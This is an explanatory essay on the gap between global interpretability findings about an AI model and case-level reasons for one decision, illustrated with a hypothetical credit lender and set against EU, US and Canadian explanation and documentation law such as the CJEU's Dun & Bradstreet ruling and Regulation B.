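# Can Understanding an AI Model Replace Reasons for Its Individual Decisions?

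## Explaining a model and explaining one of its decisions

Explainable AI research tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It overlaps with interpretability research, which studies how trained systems work internally. Both fields exist because most modern AI systems are made by a training process that sets millions or billions of numbers automatically. Nobody can find the reason for an output by reading those numbers, as an engineer can by reading the code of ordinary software.

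An auditor reviewing a lender's files might ask why the lender refused a particular applicant. An interpretability team that has studied the lender's AI can often reply that the model relies mainly on card utilisation, the share of a person's credit card limit already in use. That reply can be correct and well supported, but it describes the model in general rather than explaining the decision about this applicant.

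### A lender with two rules

A hypothetical example shows how much an explanation of a model can differ from an explanation of one of its decisions. A lender refuses anyone who meets rule U (card utilisation above 80%) or rule T (a credit file under a year old and no earlier loan). A model applies both rules to every application, and the lender follows its output. The lender refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants.

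| Rules the applicant meets | Refusals | "Utilisation" as the reason |
|---|---|---|
| U only | 160 | Right |
| T only | 20 | Wrong |
| U and T | 20 | Incomplete |

"Utilisation drives refusals" is true of this model. Of the 200 people it refuses, 180 have utilisation above 80%. Dropping rule U would cut refusals from 200 to 40, while dropping rule T instead would cut them only to 180. Any competent study of the model would rank utilisation as the most important factor.

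If the lender cites utilisation to an applicant with a ten-month-old file, no earlier loan and utilisation of 15%, the reason is false, and paying down the card will not help. For an applicant who meets both rules, the same reason is true but incomplete. That person can clear the card, apply again a month later and be refused under rule T.

Explaining is easy in this example because both rules are written down and anyone can look up which one applied. A neural network usually has no such list of rules, so researchers have to infer what the model does from experiments.

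### The working vocabulary

A model is a mathematical function that turns information about a case into a result. Each piece of information is called an input feature, such as a utilisation of 91%. The result is called the output, such as "refuse" or a 12% probability of default. A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between the input and the output. In a network that had learned the lender's rules, one activation might be high whenever utilisation passes 80%. Researchers use ablation to find out what a feature or an internal part contributes. They remove it, or replace it with something neutral, and see what changes. An example is setting every applicant's utilisation to 30% and counting the 40 refusals that remain.

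Explanations differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over its whole range of inputs, for example "refusals depend mostly on utilisation". A local explanation covers one input and those close to it, for example "this application failed because of the age of the file and the lack of an earlier loan". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives "Why did my loan get rejected?" as an example of a question that calls for a local explanation. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics* (2021) compares global and local explanations to statements about a population and about an individual, with room for subgroups in between. In lending, a subgroup could be all applicants with young files.

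*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines global and local explanations precisely. An explanation of a model *f* is a simpler model that closely approximates *f* on some region of inputs. It is global if the region is the whole range on which people mean to use *f*, and local if the region is every input *x* whose distance *d*(*x*, *x\**) from one case *x\** is at most some radius *r*. Someone has to choose the radius, and the choice affects whether the explanation is useful. If an applicant has 95% utilisation and the radius is small, every neighbour is also above 80%, so the lender refuses them all. A model that always outputs "refuse" then fits the region perfectly and counts as a local explanation, but it gives the applicant no reason for the refusal.

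So it helps to have a separate pair of terms for what people learn from an explanation. A model-level finding is a statement about how a model works across a set of inputs, usually an average, such as "without rule U, 80% of refusals disappear." A case-level reason is a statement of what caused one particular output, such as "this applicant met rule T and did not meet rule U."

Writers in quite different fields make roughly this distinction. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, separates a model's functionality, the general logic that takes it from inputs to outputs, from its behaviour, such as a particular output on a particular input. He adds that explaining a behaviour doesn't require understanding every dependency in the model; a single critically influential feature value may be enough. The ICO, the UK's data protection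 regulator, advises organisations to gather material for both a process-based explanation of how their decision-making works in general and an outcome-based explanation of what happened in a specific decision.

The two kinds of explanation also tend to serve different people. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) observe that global explainability mostly concerns developers, validators and regulators, while a customer applying for credit wants a local explanation. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of methods for language systems, also assigns local explanations to end-users. It classes mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal workings, as a global method. If that is right, the research that goes deepest into models does not by default aim to explain why a particular applicant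 was refused.

Many case-level explanations are post-hoc, which means that a separate procedure produces them after the model has given its output. For example, a program might rerun a refused application with altered figures and report which change would have led to approval. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that such explanations can be inaccurate, can be unstable under small changes of input, and have no agreed measure of correctness. They also warn that a misleading explanation can look plausible. Inaccurate explanations are low in faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did.

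Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how a decision was made from preserved evidence. The lender has it if it kept the application as submitted, the version of the model in force that day and a record of which rule applied. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to configurations, design choices and the people responsible for them. Traceability is not itself an explanation, but Mittelstadt points out that nobody can compute an explanation after the event without the right data. Traceability can also be partial. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that many logging systems keep enough data to reproduce a decision but not enough to judge whether the model was fit for the purpose or whether someone should have overridden the decision.

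### The prediction and the decision

In the invented lender's office, the model's output is the lender's decision, but in real institutions the two often differ. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue that explaining a prediction and explaining a decision are different tasks. A model may estimate the probability that an applicant will default. The lender then combines this estimate with costs and benefits, sets a threshold, and grants or refuses credit. If the interest rate is high enough, it may well lend to someone with a fairly high probability of default.

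They show with a small calculation how the two explanations can come apart. A system computes a score from three yes-or-no features, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent:

score = A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃

It acts whenever the score is at least 1. For a case with all three features, the score is 22. SHAP is a popular method that divides a score among the features by averaging each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. It assigns 10 points to A₃ and 6 each to A₁ and A₂. But A₃ cannot affect the decision, because it adds to the score only when A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those alone is enough to reach the threshold. An explanation of the decision would therefore leave out A₃, even though it would come first in an explanation of the prediction.

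A₁ and A₂ are related in the same way as rules U and T are for an applicant who meets both. Each is sufficient, so removing one changes nothing, and only removing both reverses the outcome. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore define a counterfactual explanation of a decision as a set of inputs where changing the whole set changes the decision but changing any smaller part of it does not. For the 160 applicants who meet only rule U, the set contains only utilisation. For someone who meets only rule T, there are two such sets, because either an older file or an earlier loan would have been enough. For someone who meets both rules, each set pairs utilisation with one of those two facts. One decision can thus have several correct counterfactual explanations, even when the rules are fully known.

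Decisions can also depend on people and paperwork outside the model. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose predicted probability of default exceeds 10%, and a loan officer checks the documents of the rest. If the officer refuses an applicant at 8% because their payslip can't be verified, no study of the model will reveal the reason. Singh, Cobbe and Norval argued more generally for looking beyond the model, an approach they called "decision provenance". As *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises it, accountability requires following data across technical and organisational boundaries, and inspecting the model covers only part of that route.

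### The substitution argument

There are good reasons to hope that understanding the model might be enough, since one study of a model could serve every decision it takes part in, and case-by-case methods have the weaknesses already described. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, also saw a commercial reason. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the inability to see inside models is a legal obstacle to using them in mortgage assessments, where the law requires explainable decisions. He expected interpretability to give his company an advantage in industries that value explanations. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved closer to individual cases. Its long-term aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) described a shift towards nearer-term safety work, including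 investigations of misbehaviour that often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) states, "If we can interpret a model globally, we can explain a single prediction." Other authors disagree. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) starts from the position that a global explanation need not match or contain a local one. In its example, both explanations come from the same dataset and lead to the same outcome, but the global rule relies on numerical attributes while the local rule contains categorical ones. Fernández-Loría and colleagues add that an explainable model does not guarantee explainable decisions.

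Much of this disagreement comes from the word "globally". Whoever holds both of the lender's rules in full, together with an applicant's file, can explain every refusal the model produces. Whoever holds only the summary "mainly utilisation" cannot. Mittelstadt reserves the term holistic for the complete sort of understanding, in which an observer can follow every step to every possible outcome, and considers it practical only for relatively simple models. For complex ones he thinks it may be feasible to understand particular segments or characteristics. The difficult cases are therefore those in which somebody has a partial finding about a complex model and wants to use it as the reason for one decision. The reasoning that would allow this, the substitution argument, needs four premises:

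1. The finding is true of the model.
2. It holds in this case.
3. It is specific enough to be this person's reason.
4. Someone else can check it.

If all four are true, the finding can serve as the reason for the decision. Each needs its own support.

A convincing finding about a model can be false. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and obtained statistically significant "responses" from the standard analysis. They report similar artefacts in AI research, where several methods, including causal analyses, have produced plausible explanations of networks that had random internal numbers and had learned nothing. They propose testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses and reporting how uncertain it is.

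A finding can be true of a model and still not hold in a particular case. "Utilisation drives refusals" is true of the lender's model but does not hold for the 20 people who met only rule T, and the only way to identify them is to look at their files.

It is harder to say how specific a reason should be. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine an applicant who learns that income and loan amount mattered most to a refusal, but not whether changing one would have been enough, whether both had to change, or whether even changing both would have failed. The 160 people with the right reason have a milder form of this problem, since "mainly utilisation" leaves out both the 80% line and how far above it they were. How much detail a lender owes them depends partly on the law.

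Traceability matters again here because someone else must be able to check the claim. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, describes an auditor who replays a suspicious decision and gets a different answer. Without a record of the model version and settings, the auditor cannot tell whether the difference comes from random sampling, a changed model or a changed input. At the invented lender, a second person could confirm any of the 200 refusals in a minute if someone had kept the application and the rules in force that day.

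## What laws and auditors ask about individual decisions

Some laws entitle people to know why an automated system refused them something. Others oblige companies to document their systems for supervisors. Take the applicant who met only rule T at the invented lender, with a ten-month-old credit file, no earlier loan and utilisation of 15%. A law could oblige the lender to do any of these things:

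- keep a record of the refusal, such as the application and the rules in force that day
- disclose the system's role, for instance that a model decided and no employee reviewed the result
- give the main reasons, here the young file and the lack of an earlier loan
- provide a basis for challenge, meaning enough information to dispute the refusal and a person who must consider the dispute
- describe the whole model, including its purpose, its training data and its error rate

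A description of the whole model would be the same for all 1,000 applicants, while the other items are about this particular applicant. The table sorts the main European, US and Canadian rules in this way, as of December 2026.

| Rule | What it requires | Who receives it | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Main reasons, as a basis for challenge | Affected person | Now |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Main reasons and a basis for challenge | Credit applicant | Since 20 November 2026 |
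| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main reasons | Affected person | Since 2 August 2026, though its reach is uncertain |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | A record | Companies running the system, and authorities | From 2 December 2027 for credit |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Description of the whole model | Organisation using the system | From 2 December 2027 for credit |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Description of the whole model | Authorities and outside assessors | From 2 December 2027 for credit |
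| US Regulation B | Main reasons, and a record | Credit applicant; the lender keeps the record | Now |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Description of the whole model | The institution and its supervisor | From 1 May 2027 |

### A refusal over ten euros a month

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant the general logic of the system or the reasons for one decision. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a specific decision. The same phrase appears in the articles on what a company must tell people when it collects their data, before there is any decision to explain. The GDPR does mention an explanation of "the decision reached", but only in a recital,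 an introductory passage that guides interpretation but is not binding.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, named in the file as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency had told her only a score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything more.

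An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The agency added nothing, and the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling. When CK challenged them, the next court noticed that the score the agency had disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The explanation she received was apparently for a different calculation from the one behind the refusal.

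That court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell CK. The expert said it had to disclose at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The intervals matter to an applicant because, if a scoring system treats every utilisation between 80% and 100% alike, paying a card down from 95% to 85% won't change the score. The expert also wanted a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check that the agency had applied the same rule to everyone.

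The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The judges derived this from the purpose of the right. Another article of the GDPR lets people express their view on an automated decision and contest it, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

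Handing over the algorithm is insufficient for the same reason. A complex formula, or a detailed account of every step, is neither concise nor intelligible, so it does not help an ordinary person contest the decision. A company also can't use complexity as an excuse for saying nothing. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the case, says this "could in particular be appropriate", so it is an option for national courts rather than a requirement.

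The court's suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. The invented lender could tell the applicant who met only rule T that a file over a year old would have led to approval. An applicant who met both rules would need to hear that clearing the card would not have been enough. The statement "Our model relies mainly on utilisation" would be inadequate for both, because it does not describe how the lender used their data. The lender could probably satisfy the court by setting out both rules in plain language next to the applicant's own figures. So a general description can meet the duty if it is complete and simple enough for a person to apply it to their own case, which few neural networks allow.

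The judgment also dealt with the two conflicting scores. If the national court confirmed the discrepancy, the agency would have to explain it and how it had reached the result that counted against CK. A clear explanation would not be enough, since it could describe a calculation that nobody used for the decision.

The CJEU required a company that claims a trade secret to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which must then weigh the interests in each case and decide how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not permit a rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An authority may therefore see a formula that the person never sees, and can check a short explanation against it.

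### When one company scores and another decides

The Vienna case was on hold until the CJEU decided another case about credit scores, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The agency had calculated a score that a bank used to refuse a loan. GDPR rights over automated decisions apply only if there is a decision, and one could argue that the agency just supplied a number and the bank made the decision.

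That argument would have left the applicant with nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank usually does not know how the agency calculates the score and the agency could say that it had decided nothing. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' warning of a gap in legal protection and their observation that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". They held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

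When a lender follows a model's score almost automatically, explaining the score explains most of the decision. It explains much less when the score is one of several considerations, as when a loan officer refuses an applicant with an acceptable score because of an unverified payslip.

Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) covers more of these mixed cases, because it applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person takes part. The consumer can ask the creditor for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. National laws implementing the directive had to apply from 20 November 2026, so courts have had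 almost no time to interpret them.

### The AI Act's files and its separate right

The EU's AI Act sets further rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes for the leasing industry.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the purposes of these logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and letting the organisation that uses it watch how it operates. Reconstructing one person's refusal is not on the list, though a good log might make it possible. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public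 places, so a lender and its supplier must work out for themselves which events to log.

A 2026 paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors would not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together. Many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what, which system logs do not record. This reading is stricter than the article's wording, but it fits the case of the unverified payslip, where the loan officer's step decided the outcome.

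*Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A lender's staff would need to know what a 12% probability of default means and when not to trust it, but they would not need a reason for each prediction.

Developers must also draw up technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market. The list of contents in the European Commission's *Annex IV* includes:

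- the system's purpose, versions and architecture
- its "general logic", what it optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters"
- the training data and how the developer selected and labelled it
- test results, and accuracy for particular persons or groups
- the measures that help deployers interpret its outputs

That last item is the closest Annex IV comes to individual cases, but it concerns the means of interpreting outputs, not the interpretation of any particular output. The documentation exists to show authorities and outside assessors that the system complies. The amended text on EUR-Lex allows small and medium-sized firms, and now somewhat larger ones, to provide it on a simplified form.

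The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person significantly affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision only has to be based on the output of one of the listed high-risk systems, so the right also applies when an employee made the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

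Commentators disagree about how much Article 86 adds. A legal commentary from AlgoSoc expects its practical effect to be limited, because the GDPR already provides a similar right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not mention challenging decisions, but the CJEU's reasoning about the GDPR supports BEUC's reading by analogy, since the court derived the content of the GDPR right from what a person needs to contest a decision. The analogy is limited because the court could base its reasoning on the GDPR's explicit right to contest.

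In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponed rules include Articles 12 and 13 and the duty to produce the Annex IV documentation. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The postponement did not cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

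It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It covers high-risk systems from the Act's list, but the provision that makes listed systems high-risk is among the postponed rules. Also, under the amended transitional article, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules start only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, that would let a bank running a 2025 credit model refuse Article 86 requests until it significantly changes the design. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list directly and that the legislators chose not to delay Article 86. For now, a refused applicant has a stronger case under the GDPR.

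The same European Parliament and Council regulation strengthened the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office can order companies within its remit to give it access to their AI systems, explain those systems, and retain the data and documents it needs to check compliance. National supervision is more uneven. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress, only a limited number of member states had notified their official contact points.

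### Adverse action notices in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Congress passed the Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex and marital status. In 1976 it added the duty to give reasons and extended the ban to race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds. The Senate committee behind the 1976 changes expected the duty to discourage discrimination, because lenders would know they had to explain themselves. It also expected refused applicants to learn where their credit was weak, and to be able to correct the mistake when a lender had acted on wrong information.

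All of this depends on the reasons being true, since an applicant who receives a false one has nothing real to correct.

Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. An adverse action notice must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the required score is not enough. For consumer credit, the lender must keep the application, the information it used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months. The regulation does not list the model version among the records to keep.

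The regulation's official interpretation requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CJEU expects more explanation than this. A US lender could cite the age of the credit file without telling the applicant that another two months would have been enough.

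Courts have looked beyond the wording of a notice to the lender's actual reasons. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the lender's notice told an applicant that his credit references were insufficient. The lender actually objected to the kind of credit he had previously handled, and a federal appeals court found the stated reason only indirectly related to that objection.

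For scoring systems, the official interpretation gives two sample methods of choosing reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors with the largest shortfalls. One uses the average for all applicants, the other the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Lenders may use any other method that gives substantially similar results. An invented scorecard with a pass mark of 80 shows how much the choice of average can matter:

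| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| Age of file | 10 | 20 | 24 |
| Income | 30 | 32 | 31 |
| Total | 60 | 87 | 80 |

The applicant's shortfalls against all applicants are 15 points for utilisation, 10 for age of file and 2 for income. Against those who just passed, they are 5, 14 and 1. A lender giving only one reason would name utilisation under the first method and age of file under the second, and either would follow the official guidance. Naming both factors removes the conflict here, but even on a simple scorecard, the "principal" reason depends partly on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The official methods also assume that each factor has its own points, which is not how most machine-learning models work.

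The invented lender's rules U and T resemble what the official interpretation calls automatic denial, where one fact is enough for a refusal, not a scorecard. In such cases, the lender must disclose the specific factor. It would have to tell the 20 people who met only rule T about their files and the absence of an earlier loan. It should tell the 20 who met both rules about those factors and utilisation, since both rules produced the refusal.

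The interpretation also distinguishes the reasons for a score from the reasons for a decision. Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders who use a credit score against someone to disclose the main factors that lowered it. Listing those factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for refusing the application. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make a similar distinction in their work on predictions and decisions.

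The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars applying these rules to AI. In 2022, it said that a lender can't escape the duty because its algorithm is too complicated or opaque to understand. In 2023, it warned lenders against just ticking the closest reason on a sample form. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what they bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

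Withdrawing the circulars removed a clear official statement about AI, but it did not allow lenders to give vaguer reasons. The circulars explained existing law and had no binding force of their own, and the statute, Regulation B and the official interpretation all remained. The bureau's 2026 rule amending Regulation B left the notice requirements in place. It dealt mainly with claims over neutral policies that disadvantage one group more than another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) still treat the duty as current law in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They argue that both the text of the rules and the purposes behind them require the stated reasons to reflect the real basis of the model's decision.

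### Why one filing does not serve both purposes

Financial supervisors care about models because a bad one can lose a bank a great deal of money. From 1 May 2027, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions will apply its Guideline E-23 on model risk to the banks, insurers and other institutions it regulates. The guideline covers AI and machine learning as well as older statistical models. Institutions should know which models they have, rate how risky each one is, and control it from the first proposal through validation and monitoring to retirement. The guideline does not require them to send a notice to customers they refuse.

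Model-level findings belong in the documentation prepared under E-23 and Annex IV. The invented lender could truthfully write there that utilisation is the most important factor and give the supporting figures. A supervisor could use those figures to judge whether the lender relies too heavily on one piece of data. If the lender copied the same finding into 200 notices, it would be false or incomplete for 40 people. Being right on average would not excuse those 40 notices under Regulation B.

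The lender also could not satisfy a supervisor by handing over 200 correct notices, because they would contain nothing about the training data, the tests, the accuracy for different groups or the 800 people the lender accepted. A lender might give every refused applicant an accurate reason and still be using a model that predicts default badly.

If the lender keeps both rules and every application, it can produce the notices and the supervisor's figures from the same files. If the documentation contains only partial findings, someone has to work on each refusal separately.

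*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) builds this division into an experiment. It takes circuits, subsets of a model's internal parts that researchers identify as carrying out a task, and turns each into a short regulatory statement. One version is for overseers under Annex IV, and another, centred on which part of the input mattered, is for affected people under Article 86. The experiment compares the statements produced by different but defensible ways of running the analysis. Even in the simplest version for affected people, which allowed only two possible statements, 39.5% of pairs of analyses produced different ones. A statement can therefore have the right form for Article 86 and still depend on how the analyst ran the analysis. The study covers one small language model and one task, so it can't show that larger systems would give the same result.

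### Whether technical explanations can meet these duties

Several researchers in law and AI writing in 2026, including Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, and also Górski, doubt that the explanations computer scientists produce can satisfy these laws. Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and two colleagues had already compared several areas of European law in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) and concluded that each requires different properties in an explanation. They judged that existing methods did not fully meet these requirements, especially on correctness and on indicating how confident one can be in the explanation.

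Shanklin and colleagues point out that researchers have many mathematical tests of whether an explanation is faithful, and that two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A lender can therefore truthfully report that its reasons passed a test, even though another respectable test would have favoured different ones. The law requires accuracy but doesn't specify a test. Shanklin and colleagues think the legal setting can narrow the choice, though in their study of a US bank's procedure for selecting reasons, some choices still had no clear justification.

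These laws can also be read as demanding much less than the technical literature supposes. The CJEU did not require a complete account of the computation, which it thought would be useless to the person receiving it. Under European guidance that the court cited, companies should find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision. Regulation B lets lenders state their reasons in a few short phrases and accepts several methods of choosing them. A lender may be able to say what would have changed a result by rerunning the application with one figure altered, without knowing anything about the inside of its model.

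This reading is persuasive about how much detail a person needs, but it doesn't lower the standard of accuracy. The European judgment concerns the procedure "actually applied", and the American interpretation concerns the factors "actually considered", so a lender needs as much evidence that a short reason is true as it would for a long one. CK received a short explanation, and the Vienna court that heard her case saw clear signs that the explanation did not match the assessment that had led to her losing the contract.

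## When a finding about many cases supports a claim about one

The substitution argument works only if a finding about a model holds in the individual case. Statisticians, philosophers and judges have long argued about when a fact about a group supports a claim about one of its members. Most of what they worked out applies to AI models too, although we can test a model in one way that is impossible with people.

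### What totals leave open

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) used the 1930 US census to compare correlations among people with correlations among places. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that is positive when two things tend to occur together and negative when one tends to occur without the other.

Among individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was +0.118. About 9.9% of people born abroad were illiterate, against 3.1% of those born in the United States. Robinson then correlated the percentages of foreign-born and illiterate residents across the Census Bureau's nine divisions of states, and got −0.619. Anyone who had only the second figure would have guessed that immigrants were more literate than natives. The likely explanation is that immigrants had mostly settled in parts of the country where literacy was high.

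Even when the correlations across groups had the right sign, they overstated the correlation among individuals. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine divisions.

The mistake of inferring individual behaviour from group figures is now known as the ecological fallacy. Robinson traced it to the fact that a table's row and column totals do not determine the numbers in its cells. The invented lender has 180 applicants with utilisation above 80%, and it refuses 200 of its 1,000 applicants. From those two totals alone, nobody could tell whether it refuses all 180 or none of them. Robinson also explained that the fallacy was so common because the researchers he criticised wanted to know about individuals but had data only on areas, and used the area data instead without saying so.

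AI developers are usually better placed, since they can store the output for every case. But reporting only an average loses that detail. "Ablating this component cuts refusals from 80% to 40%" gives the overall refusal rates without showing how many cases changed in each direction.

### One applicant in several groups

A refused applicant who meets both rules belongs to several groups at once, and each group suggests a different answer to whether dropping rule U would have reversed the refusal.

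| Group | Refusals | Share that dropping rule U would reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone refused | 200 | 80% |
| Those with utilisation above 80% | 180 | 89% |
| Those with a young file and no earlier loan | 40 | 0% |

All three percentages are correct, but dropping rule U would not have helped this applicant. Philosophers call the choice of which group to use the reference class problem. A narrower group isn't necessarily a better guide, since the second group is narrower than the first but its percentage is more misleading here. An average settles an individual case only when everyone in the group would respond the same way, as in the third row.

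Such groups are easy to find when the rules are written down. With a neural network, nobody knows beforehand which characteristics to group by, and the groups soon become too small for reliable averages. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that the problem is more manageable when a system makes predictions about many people at once, and that purely statistical tools can reduce it across all the predictions together. Those tools still can't solve it for one individual.

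### When two causes are each enough

Philosophers also distinguish general causation from actual causation. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) gives "smoking causes lung cancer" as an example of general causation, and the claim that one man's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer as an example of actual causation. "High utilisation causes refusals" is a general claim about a model, whereas a reason for an individual decision is a claim about actual causation.

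Under the usual legal test for actual causation, something caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred "but for" it. This works for the applicant who met only rule T, because the lender would have approved the loan but for the young file. The test fails when the applicant met both rules, because either rule alone would have led to a refusal. Neither then counts as a cause, and the refusal seems to have had no cause.

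Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, when either match would have burned it down. They describe such situations with equations that show how each variable depends on others. For the lender, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, refusal equals 1 if U = 1 or T = 1. An event is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

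- The event and the outcome both happened.
- Under some setting of the other variables, changing the event changes the outcome. That setting must not disturb the process by which the event led to the outcome.
- No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

We can test whether utilisation caused the refusal by setting T to 0, as if the file were old enough. The refusal then depends on utilisation, so utilisation is a cause. Setting U to 0 shows in the same way that the file's age is also a cause.

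Halpern's 2015 version is stricter because an analyst may hold other variables only at their actual values. With T held at 1, changing U makes no difference. Only changing both reverses the refusal, so the pair is the cause and each rule is part of it. This is close to the counterfactual sets that Fernández-Loría and colleagues proposed. Halpern says he knows no convincing way to show that any one definition is right. For a refusal letter the choice hardly matters, because each rule contributes to the refusal under both definitions.

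The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test handles such cases by counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. High utilisation passes because it is sufficient by itself. The young file also passes because it is sufficient together with the lack of an earlier loan, which would not be sufficient alone. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) shows that a version of this test agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition under conditions that hold in all of Halpern and Pearl's examples.

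The order of events can also matter. In a well-known example that Halpern borrows, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. People call Suzy's throw the cause, even though Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. Similarly, if lending software checks rule U first and stops as soon as a rule applies, it never reaches rule T for an applicant who meets both. The actual cause of the refusal is then utilisation, not the young file.

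Software that always checks both rules would refuse the same people, so the difference between the two programs would show in their code but not in their refusals. Knowing how a system works internally can therefore help establish an actual cause, although the applicant would still need to hear about rule T.

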